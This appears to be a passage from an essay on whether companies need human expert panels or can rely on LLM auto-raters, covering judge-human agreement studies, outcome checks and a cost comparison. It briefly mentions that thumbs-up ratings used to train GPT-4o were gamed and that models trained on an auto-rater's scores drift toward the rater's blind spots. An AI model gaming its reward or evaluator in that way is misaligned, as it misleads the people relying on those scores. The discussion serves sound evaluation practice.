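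When answers can be checked, a team may need very little human grading. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an auto-rater compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. It agreed with human raters 88% of the time, and in nearly all the disagreements it rejected an answer that they accepted. The human raters didn't need specialist legal knowledge because they had the same official answers.

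*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also found that models ranked structured answers and scientific plots much as people did, because the criteria referred to visible features. On essays, a model's scores could have the same distribution as human scores without separating strong essays from weak ones.

For a fixed benchmark, one careful validation may be enough. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts on three kinds of score, and on each the judges agreed with the experts within the range that the experts agreed with one another. Paying those experts to repeat the check every month would add little while the judges and the type of answer stayed the same.

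Auto-raters are tempting where experts are scarce, but the case for them is harder to verify there. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), human graders of German tax-law answers varied a lot, and the auto-rater followed their average fairly well, but on only 59 statements. *BenGER* (2026) also found that an auto-rater's scores for German law answers fell within the wide spread of human scores. But when *BenGER* compared GPT-5.4 mini with a single expert, it passed the alternative annotator test on human-written answers and failed on answers written by language models. The expert didn't grade blind, which may have affected the result. Still, most teams use auto-raters on model-written answers, so validating them only on human-written answers isn't enough.

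Other specialist results are worse. In an 18-case check reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer*, two radiologists' scores agreed at 0.74, while Claude's agreed with one radiologist's at 0.22 and the other's at 0.25. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution, so one university's validation may not hold at another.

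An auto-rater can also hide a legitimate disagreement between experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but the models overwhelmingly followed the majority reading. A company that picked the model that agreed most with human graders would adopt that reading without deciding to.

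Better judge models may not remove the need for experts, because the models they grade will improve too. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Being good at a task also doesn't guarantee good grading. According to *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, models' answers scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than clinicians' on a five-point scale in an earlier Rwandan study. The models used as judges in the later study still failed to recognise demographic bias.

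When an evaluation is meant to measure human preference, people's judgments are the standard, and an auto-rater can only predict them. If customers find a reply cold, an auto-rater that rates it warm is wrong by definition. Hossain and colleagues tested two groups of frontier judges on the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and the groups matched the reference preferences only 65% and 71% of the time on average, far below their results on RewardBench. Some of those labels are surely noisy, but a model can't work out which reply people prefer just by knowing more mathematics or law.

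### User outcomes and AI-assisted review

A company might check outcomes instead of using a panel, since outcomes don't depend on any grader's opinion. The kettle seller could check whether the refund arrived when promised and whether the customer had to write again.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) shows why this independence is valuable. In its experiments, language models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare how real users respond to two versions of a product. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than they agreed with the actual results. A jury of these judges would have given confident, reproducible answers that were often wrong.

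Outcomes can take weeks to appear, and many have several possible causes. A customer may write again because the courier lost the parcel, or stay silent after a bad reply because complaining takes too long. Some outcomes are also easy to game, as the thumbs-up ratings used to train GPT-4o showed.

In medicine, people often need to interpret the outcome as well. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a protocol for another study in Rwanda, describes four planned panels of three doctors. The doctors will first judge from a consultation transcript whether a referral was appropriate, then use follow-up information from 5 or 14 days later to judge whether it was correct.

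The other alternative is to let auto-raters choose which outputs people read. After MagicSchool's rework, its difficult cases raised few enough alarms for people to read them all. A team could also send people the outputs on which a jury disagrees. In Kohli's main experiment, people would have read 681 of the 1,000 pairs, including about 251 of the jury's 280 errors. The jury was unanimous on the other 29, so the reviewers would not have seen them.

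AI-assisted review is an efficient way to find failures, but reviewers should also check a random sample of the outputs the AI did not flag, and they should record their own verdicts before seeing the AI's.

### Whether the panel is worth its cost

A panel saves money when it finds a harmful change sooner than complaints would. Suppose the seller handles 1,500 cases a month, and a change like the refurbished-kettle sale makes the auto-rater pass 90 more bad replies per 1,000 cases. That is 135 extra undetected failures a month. If each costs $20 in staff time and lost goodwill, the change costs $2,700 a month until somebody notices it.

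Suppose one such change happens each year, and customers' complaints would reveal it after four months. Grading 300 replies takes 15 hours and costs $600 at $40 an hour. On average, a monthly check would find the change after half a month, and a quarterly check after a month and a half.

| | Monthly check | Quarterly check |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of grading | $7,200 | $2,400 |
| Yearly losses avoided | $9,450 | $6,750 |
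| Net saving | $2,250 | $4,350 |
| Net saving with ten times the traffic | $87,300 | $65,100 |

The small seller should check quarterly, while a company with ten times the traffic should check monthly. The sample doesn't have to grow with the traffic, so large companies get much more from the same panel. If harmful changes occurred only once every three years, monthly checks would cost the small seller more than they saved, but quarterly checks would still roughly break even if grading were cheap enough or errors slightly more expensive.

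These figures assume that the check detects the change and that the team fixes it promptly. The calculation also suits refunds better than medical advice. One missed error in medical advice can cause serious harm, so a company can't base the amount of checking on staff costs alone.

### Which tasks justify a panel

A standing panel makes sense when the outputs keep changing, a program can't check them, and mistakes are serious or numerous. An occasional audit is enough when the task and the auto-rater are stable, or when there is too little traffic to justify more.

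| Task | Human check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code that must pass tests, or a refund that must go through | No regular human grading | A program can check the result |
| Answers to fixed questions with an official key | Audit when the model, prompt or type of answer changes | The standard is explicit and the task is stable |
| A small company's support replies under a stable policy | Quarterly audit, plus one after a major change | More frequent checks may cost more than they save |
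| Medical or legal advice from a changing system | Small standing panel of experts | Local knowledge matters and models may share blind spots |
| High-volume writing that people are meant to like | Standing panel drawn from the audience | People's preferences set the standard |
| A system in training on an auto-rater's scores | Standing panel for as long as the training continues | Training favours mistakes that the auto-rater misses |

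Most products include more than one of these tasks. The seller can use ordinary code to check that a refund went through, audit each quarter how the auto-rater applies the refund policy, and ask a few customers whether the replies are clear.
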